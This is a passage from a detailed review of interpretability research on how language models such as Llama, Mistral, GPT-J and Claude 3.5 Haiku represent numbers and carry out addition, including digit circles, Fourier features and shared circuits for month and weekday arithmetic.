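The angle of the output then gives the digit. The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. A number counted as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over layers 3 and up, the probes recovered 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral.

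They repeated this with numbers written in other bases. Base 5 reached 67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral, and none of the other bases from 2 to 14 exceeded 16%. Mistral's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, which would readily explain why the model represents digits separately. But Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so the token for 375 doesn't show that the number contains a 7.

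A probe that read the whole number as one of 2,000 positions on a single circle was right at most about 1% of the time. Levy and Geva conclude that a representation of the whole value is too imprecise for arithmetic. But adjacent positions on that circle are only 0.18° apart, and a reading that is off by 1 counts as a failure. Haiku's magnitude pathway can be useful with an error of up to 5, so the probe's failure does not rule out a rough representation of the number's size.

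A causal test on Llama 3 8B used prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated the circle representing one digit by half a turn at layer 3. This should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around after 9, so rotating the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close to the intended number, for example with the correct digit changed but its new value off by one. Choosing a number at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time, and moving the vector in a straight line towards the target succeeded less than 1% of the time.

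The digit circles affect the answer, but they are unlikely to be everything the model uses. Levy and Geva had to multiply the reversed digit signal by 19 to get even these results. They suggest that the model may hold other representations of the same number, or that it had already passed some information on before layer 3.

### A line or a logarithmic scale

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained probes on two models from the Llama 2 family and on Mistral 7B, using sums of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. Despite the title, the probes predicted the logarithm of a number:

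log₂ *x* ≈ *W* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the model's vector, and *W* and *b* are fitted. The probe is linear, but its scale is logarithmic, so 100 and 200 are as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values, but in every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the right number.

A scale with constant relative precision suits a rough estimate of a small sum. Near 95, an error of 5% is slightly less than 5, which is about the most the last-digit pathway can correct. Near 950, the same relative error is 47.5, so the model would need another source for the tens digit. In principle, this could be a circle of period 100 or a separate representation of the tens digit.

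Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral 7B's vectors in the direction of larger numbers while the model added four-digit numbers. When they did this in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. For example, it answered 2936 + 3519 with 12515 instead of 6455. This direction therefore influences the size of the answer, but the experiment does not show that the model calculates along it, because any larger answer counted as a success.

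Another of their experiments agrees better with the digit account. In the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced the vector at one digit of the first number with the vector from the same place in 9999. If the vector at the 6 carried the value of everything read so far, replacing it should have turned 56 into 99. Mistral 7B instead answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so only that digit had changed. Replacing the vector at each of the other three digits also changed only that digit. Zhu and colleagues could read the value of the partial number from these positions, but the model evidently did not use it there.

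Recent work gives the logarithmic scale more support. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe in Mistral 7B recovered a number's logarithm almost perfectly (R² above 0.998), whether the number was in decimal or scientific notation. In another test, the probe accounted for only 51% of the variation.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In every layer of the upper half of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted these distances better than differences between the numbers themselves. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same result. Cacioli uses this to reconcile earlier studies that found a line with those that found a logarithmic curve. A smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight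 over a short stretch, so a linear probe can still read values from it.

Cacioli also considers digit structure real but less important, because the logarithm explained 55–63% of the variation in distances and the number of digits only 8–15%. This is not a fair test of the digit account, which concerns the values of the digits rather than how many there are. The 26 numbers were 1 to 9, 15, and sixteen others that all end in 0, so features for the last digit had almost no chance to appear above 10. Cacioli planned to check for leftover periodic patterns only if the simpler models fitted badly, and the check never ran because they did not.

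The causal evidence for the scale is also modest. When Cacioli moved Llama's vectors along the size direction while it compared quantities, the model's probabilities changed by 2.8 percentage points at layer 5, about four times as much as with random directions. The same change had almost no effect at layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest. Moving vectors along one straight direction could miss a layer that uses size in a more complicated way, but the result is a reason not to treat a clear arrangement as proof that the model uses it.

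A model can represent a number's size on a logarithmic scale and also use sine and cosine waves, and probes suggest that the waves are more precise. Kadlčík and colleagues found that they could recover numbers from embeddings better with a sine and cosine probe than with the regression used by Zhu and colleagues. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* describes waves as the dominant scheme for numbers in ordinary sentences too.

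### Why digits and waves look alike

It is harder to decide between waves and decimal digits, because any record of the last digit automatically produces waves. Suppose a neuron's activity *f*(*n*) depends only on the last digit of *n*. It then has the same value at *n* and at *n* + 10:

*f*(*n* + 10) = *f*(*n*)

The waves that make up such a sequence must also repeat after ten steps, so their periods must be 10 divided by a whole number *k*. For *k* = 1 to 5, the periods are 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. Larger values of *k* add nothing new, because at whole numbers a wave with *k* = 6 is indistinguishable from one with *k* = 4, and so on. The most general form is therefore

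*f*(*n*) = *c* + Σ *A*ₖ cos(2π*kn*/10 − φₖ), summed over *k* from 1 to 5

with a height *A*ₖ and a shift φₖ for each wave. The constant contributes one adjustable value, the first four waves contribute two each, and the period-2 wave contributes one, since at whole numbers it can only alternate. That makes ten values, exactly enough to match any ten activity levels for the digits 0 to 9.

A neuron that is active only for numbers ending in 8 is an extreme case. Nothing about it suggests a circle, but if we write θ for 2π(*n* − 8)/10, its activity is

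1/10 + (1/5)(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ + cos 4θ) + (1/10) cos 5θ

This equals 1 when *n* ends in 8 and 0 otherwise. A Fourier transform of this neuron would show peaks at all five periods, including the four that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. We therefore can't tell from those peaks alone whether a model has circles or ten unrelated digit detectors.

The tens digit causes a similar problem. A circle for the tens digit stays in one place from 30 to 39 and jumps by 36° at 40, while a smooth circle of period 100 turns by 3.6° at every number. These are different representations, but about 97% of the stepped circle's power is also at period 100. Its largest other peaks, at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, each have only around 1% of the power, so a researcher could easily dismiss them as noise.

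In their conclusion, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. So for the units digit, Levy and Geva's circle is the same as the helix's period-10 circle.

### Tests that could separate them

More detailed measurements can still show how a model arranges the digits. Two extreme possibilities for the last digit are ten clusters in no particular order and a single smooth circle. They make different predictions:

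| | Ten unordered clusters | One smooth circle |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks in the spectrum | All five periods, about equally strong | Period 10 only |
| Dimensions needed | 9 | 2 |
| Distance from numbers ending in 0 | About the same for every other digit | More than three times as far to 5 as to 1 |
| Effect of relabelling the digits at random | None | The circle no longer fits |

By the criteria in this table, the known models fall between a single circle and unordered clusters. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL has strong waves at four of the five periods during addition, but not at 10/3. Unordered clusters should produce that peak too, so the digits must have some order, but a single circle would produce only one of the four. GPT-J's helix uses periods 2, 5 and 10 for the last digit, which takes five dimensions. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL to multiply, the missing 10/3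 period appeared, so the digits may be more independent in that task.

A circular probe can be accurate even when the model has no circle, so its accuracy does not settle the question. If ten clusters span nine dimensions, a linear map can send them to any ten points in a plane, including ten points on a circle.

Principal component analysis is better evidence here because it does not use digit labels. Levy and Geva averaged the layer 5 vectors of all numbers with the same tens digit in Llama 3 8B, then applied this analysis. The ten averages appeared around a circle in the right order. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports both clear digit clusters and a circular layout in deeper layers, which suggests that a model can have both.

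Kantamneni and Tegmark's shuffling test, described earlier, cannot answer this question either, because shuffling all the numbers destroys digit clusters as well as circles. A more specific test would relabel only the last digits, in the same way for every number. For example, every 3 might become an 8 and every 8 a 1. A full set of digit clusters would fit the new labels as well as the old ones, but a circle would fit them less well.

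The simplest test for the tens digit is where 39 lies. On a smooth circle, it is 3.6° from 40 and 32.4° from 30, but on a stepped circle it coincides with 30 and is 36° from 40. A stepped circle would also put 93 and 95 in the same place. In GPT-J, 93 lies between 89 and 95, which favours a smooth curve, although Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this on a circle they had fitted with a smooth formula.

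### From a bag to a graph

The conflict between waves and heuristics depends partly on whether one measures a neuron's input or its output. For example, a wave of period 5 that peaks at numbers with remainder 2 has a height of 1 at those numbers, 0.31 at remainders 1 and 3, and −0.81 at remainders 0 and 4. A neuron that receives this Fourier feature as input and is active only above 0.5 will respond to 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on, so its output is a modulo heuristic.

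Ranges and digit patterns can arise in the same way. If a wave of period 100 peaks at 65 and the threshold is 0.95, the neuron is active from 60 to 70, from 160 to 170, and so on. Nikankin and colleagues' program would label this neuron "tens digit 6".

They found such a neuron in the last layer of Llama 3 8B. The ten number tokens whose scores it raises most all end in 63 or 64. A detector for the tens digit would favour numbers ending in 60 or 69 just as much, so this neuron's effect looks more like a peak on a continuous scale than a decimal digit. However, the top ten tokens reveal little about how it affects other numbers.

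Both groups studied GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of its neurons, before the threshold, and Nikankin and colleagues matched rules to the neurons' outputs. Much of what they describe could therefore be the same mechanism. The waves did not fully reproduce what the neurons do, so other kinds of feature may also be involved.

Nikankin and colleagues show one candidate in Llama 3 8B, a neuron that responds to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8. The tokens it promotes most include 96, 192, 288, 384 and 768. The helix has no period of 8. Divisibility by 8 depends on a number's last three digits together, so a model that represented digits separately would have to combine them first.

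Haiku's features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95 are further candidates. Up to 999, only 95 and 950 to 959 start with 95. A sum of enough waves can reproduce any list of 1,000 values, but no small set of periods picks out these eleven numbers. Such a feature is defined by how a number is written, not by its approximate size or its remainders.

The Anthropic researchers who traced 36+59 confirmed much of the "bag of heuristics" account in Haiku, but suggested calling it a "graph of heuristics" because the rules feed into one another, as in the last-digit pathway. Nikankin and colleagues had already seen some of this structure in neurons that respond to only one of the input numbers. These neurons often do not raise the scores of plausible answers, and appear to prepare information for later layers.

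Whether a graph of heuristics counts as an algorithm depends largely on the definition of "algorithm". How the graph combines two numbers is a more concrete question. The Clock algorithm would use the same operation, a rotation, for every pair of digits, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair. A single model might do both, since Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may not be the only method it uses.

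Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama 3 8B were unique to that operation. This is weak evidence against a single shared procedure. Addition and subtraction could use much of the same machinery, since they are turns in opposite directions on a circle, but a network might need different neurons to turn each way even if it used the same circles.

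### A network that adds digit by digit

A network trained only on addition can come much closer to the schoolbook method. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The model reads each digit as a separate token and writes the answer from left to right. It trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions and learned to answer new ones with few errors.

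They broke addition down into three simple tasks for each column:

- add the two digits and keep only the last digit of the result
- check whether the column produces a carry
- check whether the column adds up to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right will pass through it

The network's three attention heads divide this work. To write the thousands digit, one head adds the digits in the thousands column, another checks the hundreds column for a carry or a 9, and the third checks the tens column for a carry. The MLP layer then combines the results. The first head has ten possible results, the second three and the third two, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each. They did not test this step, but they did test the heads. Replacing the output of the digit-adding head with its average raised the loss on sums without carries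 from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

This is much closer to a procedure one could write down than anything researchers have found in Llama or GPT-J. No part of it estimates the size of the whole sum. The task also encourages this approach, because the network receives every digit separately and never has to represent a number as a whole. By contrast, Llama 3 8B receives 375 as one token and has to extract the digits itself.

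Even so, the small network sometimes adds incorrectly. It handles 45 + 55 = 100, where a carry from the units passes through one column that adds up to 9. It is unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry must pass through two such columns. Writing the leading 1 requires information from the units column, but the heads collect information only from the thousands, hundreds and tens. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from the circuit and then confirmed it. The procedure is therefore also a shortcut, since it works only because long chains of carries are rare.

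## Is the same addition circuit used outside explicit sums?

There is good evidence that two models use parts of their addition circuits outside explicit sums like "36+59=". Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one of its addition features to work out the year of a journal volume, and Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons to add plain numbers and to work out which month comes six months after August.

### Sums hidden in ordinary text

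Haiku has a lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which helps it answer 36+59. Lindsey and colleagues looked through texts for places where this feature was active. Many of the passages contained no explicit sum, but there was often a reason to expect a number ending in 5 next.

One passage was a garbled table of astronomical measurements. The earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. Another was a table of monthly costs, which had been rising by about $8,970 a month and had reached $26,880. The next entry is $35,820, so the feature probably reflects 26 thousand plus roughly 9 thousand. (The exact sum would be $35,850, so the table is slightly inconsistent.)

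The third passage was a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph for the year prediction contains five features that Lindsey and colleagues recognised from plain sums. These combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, much as rough size and last digit combine in 36+59.

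Haiku could have memorised the year of this volume, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the features. When they replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new year ends in 8, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18, and Haiku is very unlikely to have learned from real citations that volume 36 appeared in 1998. Lindsey and colleagues report this test only for the citation. In the other two passages, the only evidence is that the feature was active in a suitable place.

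Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step, as when it completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues studied this kind of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock.

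To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 on the base-10 circles it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. Goodfire, where much of the team works, describes the addition as several small problems solved in parallel, one for each circle. Llama also places the months around a circle, as the next part of the evidence will show, but it does not appear to add on that circle. A circle with twelve 30° steps could also give the right answer, since starting at 240° for August and adding 180° for six months gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of February.

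Llama's mistakes were an early hint that it may not add months by moving around a circle, where the step from December to January is like any other. It was right every time when the month's number plus the offset came to 12 or less, but only 55.0% of the time for larger sums. Accuracy also fell when the sum passed the end of the cycle for hours (from 100% to 60.6%) and weekdays (from 95.2% to 64.9%).

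Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where Llama combines the month and the offset. This method looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. It trains them so that copying values along them from one prompt to another changes the answer as expected. For instance, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

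Such swaps, using eight directions at the last token just before the MLP in layer 18, worked 93.4% of the time for the starting month and 97.5% for the offset. Just after that MLP, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swaps of the result began to work. The MLP therefore does much of the adding. The same layer also mattered for weekdays, hours and plain sums, although the researchers trained the directions separately for each task.

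They then copied results between tasks. Inserting the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months should make Llama answer February. On month questions, this worked about as often as Llama answers correctly on its own, and it worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three kinds of question. They also did the reverse, inserting the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum. Llama then answered with the expected number (here 14) or that number plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never with a month.

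The second experiment is hard to reconcile with a twelve-step circle. Llama gave different numbers for questions whose sums were 3 and 15, although both mean March and would be at the same point on such a circle. The extra 100 also makes sense if the result consists mainly of base-10 circles, because 14 and 114 fall at the same points on them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent the hundreds when it works with months.

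Llama often adds correctly even when it names the wrong month. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 (10 + 20) and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues took the results from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly and inserted them into plain sums, Llama gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. Many of the mistakes must therefore arise when Llama converts the sum into a month, a step the researchers did not analyse.

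### Finding the 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues took the fixed vector *d* that each neuron in the layer 18 MLP adds to the residual stream, and measured how much of it lies within the directions they had found for the result:

ω = ‖*Rd*‖ / ‖*d*‖

Here *R* projects the vector onto those directions, and ‖·‖ means length. A neuron that writes only to them scores 1. For plain sums there are 16 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would typically score about √(16/4096), or 0.06. Feucht and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 by eye. 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, exceeded it.

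The same search on the other tasks found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except one neuron for hours.

The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, each neuron's activity rises and falls with its group's period, and the neuron writes to the circle of the same period. One period-10 neuron responds to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, which both have the sum 13, and also to seventeen hours after 16:00, which has the sum 33. The neurons with the longest periods matter little for months and weekdays, where the sums stay small.

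Two neurons in the period-2 group track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, some of the probability moved from the correct month to the neighbouring months. One would expect this if the model still represented the approximate answer but had lost some information about parity.

They also intervened on all 28 neurons together. The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent when they changed nothing, when they set every other neuron in the layer to zero, when they set the 28 to zero, and when they reversed the sign of the 28:

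| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offset up to one cycle | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Weekdays, one to two cycles | 68.4 | 58.2 | 28.6 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Months, up to one cycle | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Months, one to two cycles | 64.9 | 70.8 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Hours, up to one cycle | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
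| Hours, one to two cycles | 69.2 | 51.7 | 29.8 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Plain sums | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Switching off 28 neurons hurt performance far more than switching off the thousands of others in the layer, so these neurons matter for all four tasks. Llama still did much better than chance without them, so other neurons must also be involved, presumably in other layers.

Reversing the neurons' signs did more harm than setting them to zero, because a neuron with the wrong sign pushes towards a wrong answer instead of contributing nothing. On a circle, reversing the sign moves a point to the opposite side, so an even sum looks odd and a last digit of 4 looks like a 9.

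The neurons also matter when the question is worded differently, though less consistently. On "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?" and similar questions, zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 50.0%. On a question about the time of a flight, Llama's accuracy was only 39.5% with no neurons zeroed. It fell to 23.0% without the 28 neurons and to 20.3% with only those neurons active, so the rest of the layer must have mattered just as much there.

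### Setting the sum by hand

Feucht and colleagues next tried to control the sum directly. They trained probes on plain sums to find the circles, then moved the internal result for questions about months, weekdays and hours to a different place on those circles. To set the sum to *n*, they moved the point on the circle with period *T* to

(α*r* cos(2π*n*/*T*), α*r* sin(2π*n*/*T*))

where *r* is the point's natural distance from the centre and α is a scaling factor. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting *n* to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the probability did move to the intended answers in all the tasks. Since the probes had learned the circles only from plain sums, this supports the idea that the tasks share them.

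However, this experiment needed the circles to be enlarged by a factor of 10, and even then the results varied between questions. The method worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The paper concludes that the circles in layer 18 may not fully override what happens in later layers. The exchanges between sums and months are more convincing evidence of a shared mechanism because they used values that the model had produced itself, though the copied directions may carry information beyond the circles.

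Llama does not number the weekdays in an obvious way. Exchanges with plain sums worked best if Monday counted as 5, but setting the sum by hand worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the 28 neurons help with weekdays, but say they don't understand the numbering. They caution that the whole mechanism may be specific to Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they studied.

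### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and confirmed such circles in Llama 3 8B. To test whether the models use these circles, they took questions such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced Monday's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector.

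That experiment shows that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds by moving around the circle. The intervention stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. Engels and colleagues found that MLP layers then compute the answer at that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the month's own token, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 had already done the addition.

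Failing to find a circle is not conclusive, because the search covered only the five directions along which the vectors vary most. Engels and colleagues had found a circle for the answer in Mistral 7B only after subtracting other components. But Llama's ability to distinguish 3 from 15 is also evidence against a circle, and it does not depend on that search.

A model can represent values on a circle without being able to calculate with them. GPT-2 represents weekdays and months on circles, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday arithmetic questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, when random guessing would give about 7 and 12.

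Such circles can come from ordinary patterns in text, without any ability to add months. Fu and colleagues cite work that found similar shapes for months in word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts, and December is as close to January as June is to July, so vectors that reflect these similarities will form a roughly circular arrangement.

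The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral 7B's vector for Monday slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle recorded time within the day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Times of day moved the vectors by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as much. Moving a day's vector halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Seven such states could be enough for a model that only needs to look up a day's number.

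### What the model learns when it practises

Todd and colleagues roughly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on months by ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, which could have taught the model a better method. They trained it on questions with sums up to 24 and tested it on questions with sums up to 96. Accuracy improved most on sums up to 24 and somewhat on sums from 25 to 36.

This training made the circles Llama already had tidier, but it did not produce a twelve-step circle, as it might have if one were easy to learn. Todd and colleagues measured how well the internal sum at layer 18 fitted an ideal circle of each period from 2 to 60, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. R² rose by an average of 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but by only about 0.04 for the other periods, including 12.

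These measurements support the account by Feucht and colleagues, but they don't show that the tidier circles caused the improvement. Putting tidier circles for the month and the offset into the original model barely raised its accuracy. That is less surprising if the original Llama usually has the right sum but fails to convert it into a month. Fine-tuning may also have improved this conversion, though nobody has tested this directly.

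### Recognising that a question is a sum

A model can reuse its addition circuit only if something first signals that addition is needed. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how Haiku recognises this in a citation or a table. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) gives a partial answer for Llama 3 8B. Its experiments inserted the internal state from a problem whose answer was *x* − *y* into a problem that required adding 5 and 3. From about layer 13, the model increasingly favoured 2, the answer to 5 − 3. The inserted state contained the operation but no numbers, and the model applied that operation to the numbers in the new problem. So Llama 3 8B seems to select the operation a few layers before it calculates the answer.

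Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared how three Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters handle symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. They found a small set of neurons in the later layers that mattered for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

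Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit. But they copied neuron activity at the token where the model produces its answer, and that activity may already have carried the result. The experiment shows convincingly that later layers can use the result from either format, but it is weaker evidence that the model calculates the result in the same way in both.

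Reuse appears more limited when the numbers themselves are written in words. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on additions and subtractions written in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and in words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

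They picked out the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most in each format. The overlap between digits and English, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was 0.145. The two sets therefore shared about a quarter of their neurons, compared with about 1% for two random sets of that size. The overlap was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian.

de Varda and colleagues also found that when a problem in words barely engaged the neurons for digits, the answer was almost always wrong. Problems that engaged them more strongly had a better chance, though many still failed. One possible reason for the poor results is that a number such as "forty-four" usually takes up several tokens, so a model has to assemble its value before it can add. August and Monday are single words with small numbers attached, which may make them easier to pass to the same circuit.

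## Where do periodic features come from, and what does a spectral peak prove?

Older word-embedding methods arrange the months in a circle without learning to add them, and number embeddings show a similar periodic structure. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined. The transformers ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The others were language models with different designs, such as Mamba and Kimi-Linear, and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, which learn one fixed vector per word.

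The raw counts of numbers in web text have the same spectral peaks because writers favour round numbers. Numbers like 50 and 200 turn up more often than numbers like 53 and 207, so the counts rise and fall every ten numbers.

### From a peak to a readable last digit

Cohen's kappa, the score that Fu and colleagues gave their probes, has a simple formula when *T* residues are equally common:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

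For the last digit, *T* is 10, so the transformer's score of 85% means the probe was right for about 87% of new numbers. For the LSTM, the probe was right only about 10% of the time, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10.

Suppose we sort the numbers from 0 to 999 into ten groups by last digit. The between-class scatter measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter measures how far the members of each group lie from their group's average. Fu and colleagues proved that the total power at period 10 and its harmonics, divided by the number of tokens, equals the between-class scatter exactly, so the within-class scatter has no effect on that power.

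Their main theorem has two halves:

- If there is no power at period *T* or its harmonics, no linear probe can read the residue modulo *T* better than chance.
- However much power there is, some embeddings with that much power give a linear probe almost no advantage over chance.

They prove the second half with embeddings that have only one dimension. Each number *n* sits on a line at

e(*n*) = *A* · (*n* mod *T*) + *B* · ⌊*n*/*T*⌋

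where ⌊*n*/*T*⌋ is *n*/*T* rounded down. For *T* = 10, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. Let *A* be 1 and take the numbers from 0 to 999:

| | *B* = 0.01 | *B* = 1 | *B* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of 27 | 7.02 | 9 | 27 |
| Position of 997 | 7.99 | 106 | 997 |
| Between-class scatter | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.08 | 833 | 83,325 |
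| Power at period 10 and harmonics | 8,250 | 8,250 | 8,250 |
| Period-10 power compared with neighbouring periods | about 1,000,000 times | about 100 times | about the same |
| Last digits a linear probe can get right | all 1,000 | at most 109 | at most 109 |

Changing *B* moves all ten averages by the same amount, so the power stays the same. With *B* = 0.01, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.99, and those ending in 8 start at 8, so a probe can separate the last digits perfectly. With *B* = 1, the groups overlap. For example, 500, 491, 482, 473, 464, 455, 446, 437, 428 and 419 have ten different last digits but all sit at 50. A probe can assign only one digit to each position, so with 109 positions it gets at most 109 numbers right, barely more than the 100 expected from guessing.

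The second half follows because multiplying *A* and *B* by the same factor can make the power as large as we like without changing how much the groups overlap, and using more numbers brings the best possible score closer to 10%.

Fu and colleagues' proof uses values of *B* more than nine times as large as *A*. At *B* = 10, the formula returns *n*, and the power at period 10 no longer stands out from its surroundings, so it would not count as a peak. The case *B* = 1 is a more useful warning because its peak is very clear, yet no probe of any kind could read the last digits.

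The proof of the first half shows only that the groups have equal averages, and such groups can still differ in other ways. For example, if three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all sit at 0, both groups average 0, but the rule "even if below −0.5" classifies five of the six correctly. This hardly affects the study's own probes, which use logistic regression, because when equally large groups have the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every input the same probability.

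### Why the LSTM's last digits were unreadable

The embeddings in these experiments have 1,024 dimensions, so the direction of the scatter matters as well as its amount. A probe works well if it can find directions along which the group averages are far apart and the members of each group are close together. A measure of this is the scatter between groups divided by the scatter within groups, taken along the best direction. For last digits, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

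The LSTM's within-class scatter was 8,569 times as large in its largest direction as in its smallest, and it hid the differences between the class averages. The Fourier spectrum can't reveal this because it sums power over all dimensions. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembled that of the raw counts, so its embeddings may have contained little information about numbers beyond how common they are.

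An unsuccessful linear probe doesn't prove that information is missing, either. In the transformer, the probe for the residue modulo 5 scored 63.5, meaning it was right about 71% of the time. But the last digit determines this residue, so the last-digit probe's predictions could have given the correct residue at least 87% of the time. Numbers ending in 2 and 7 have the same residue modulo 5, and if these two groups lie far apart, a linear probe may not be able to group them together.

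### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues next trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer on altered versions of the 10 billion tokens. Some versions limited how much context the model could use, and others changed the numbers themselves:

| Training data | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Text in windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
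| At most two numbers visible to one another | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No number visible to any other | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the original frequencies | about 0 |

All these models developed nearly the same peaks, even the one trained on random numbers. How often each number appears is therefore enough to produce the peaks, but the last digits become readable only if the training data includes context.

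The context provides at least two kinds of information. A model that never saw two numbers together still scored 45.0, so the words around a number carry information about its last digit, perhaps because prices often end in 9 and rough estimates in 0 or 5. When the numbers came from other documents, they no longer matched the surrounding words but still formed realistic sequences, and the score of 28.8 shows that these sequences are informative too. Neither source alone produces a score close to the original.

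When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on addition of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. This fits the idea that readable residues help with addition. But the model trained on random numbers had also had no chance to learn anything else about how people use numbers, such as which ones are larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the residues.

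### Architecture and optimizer

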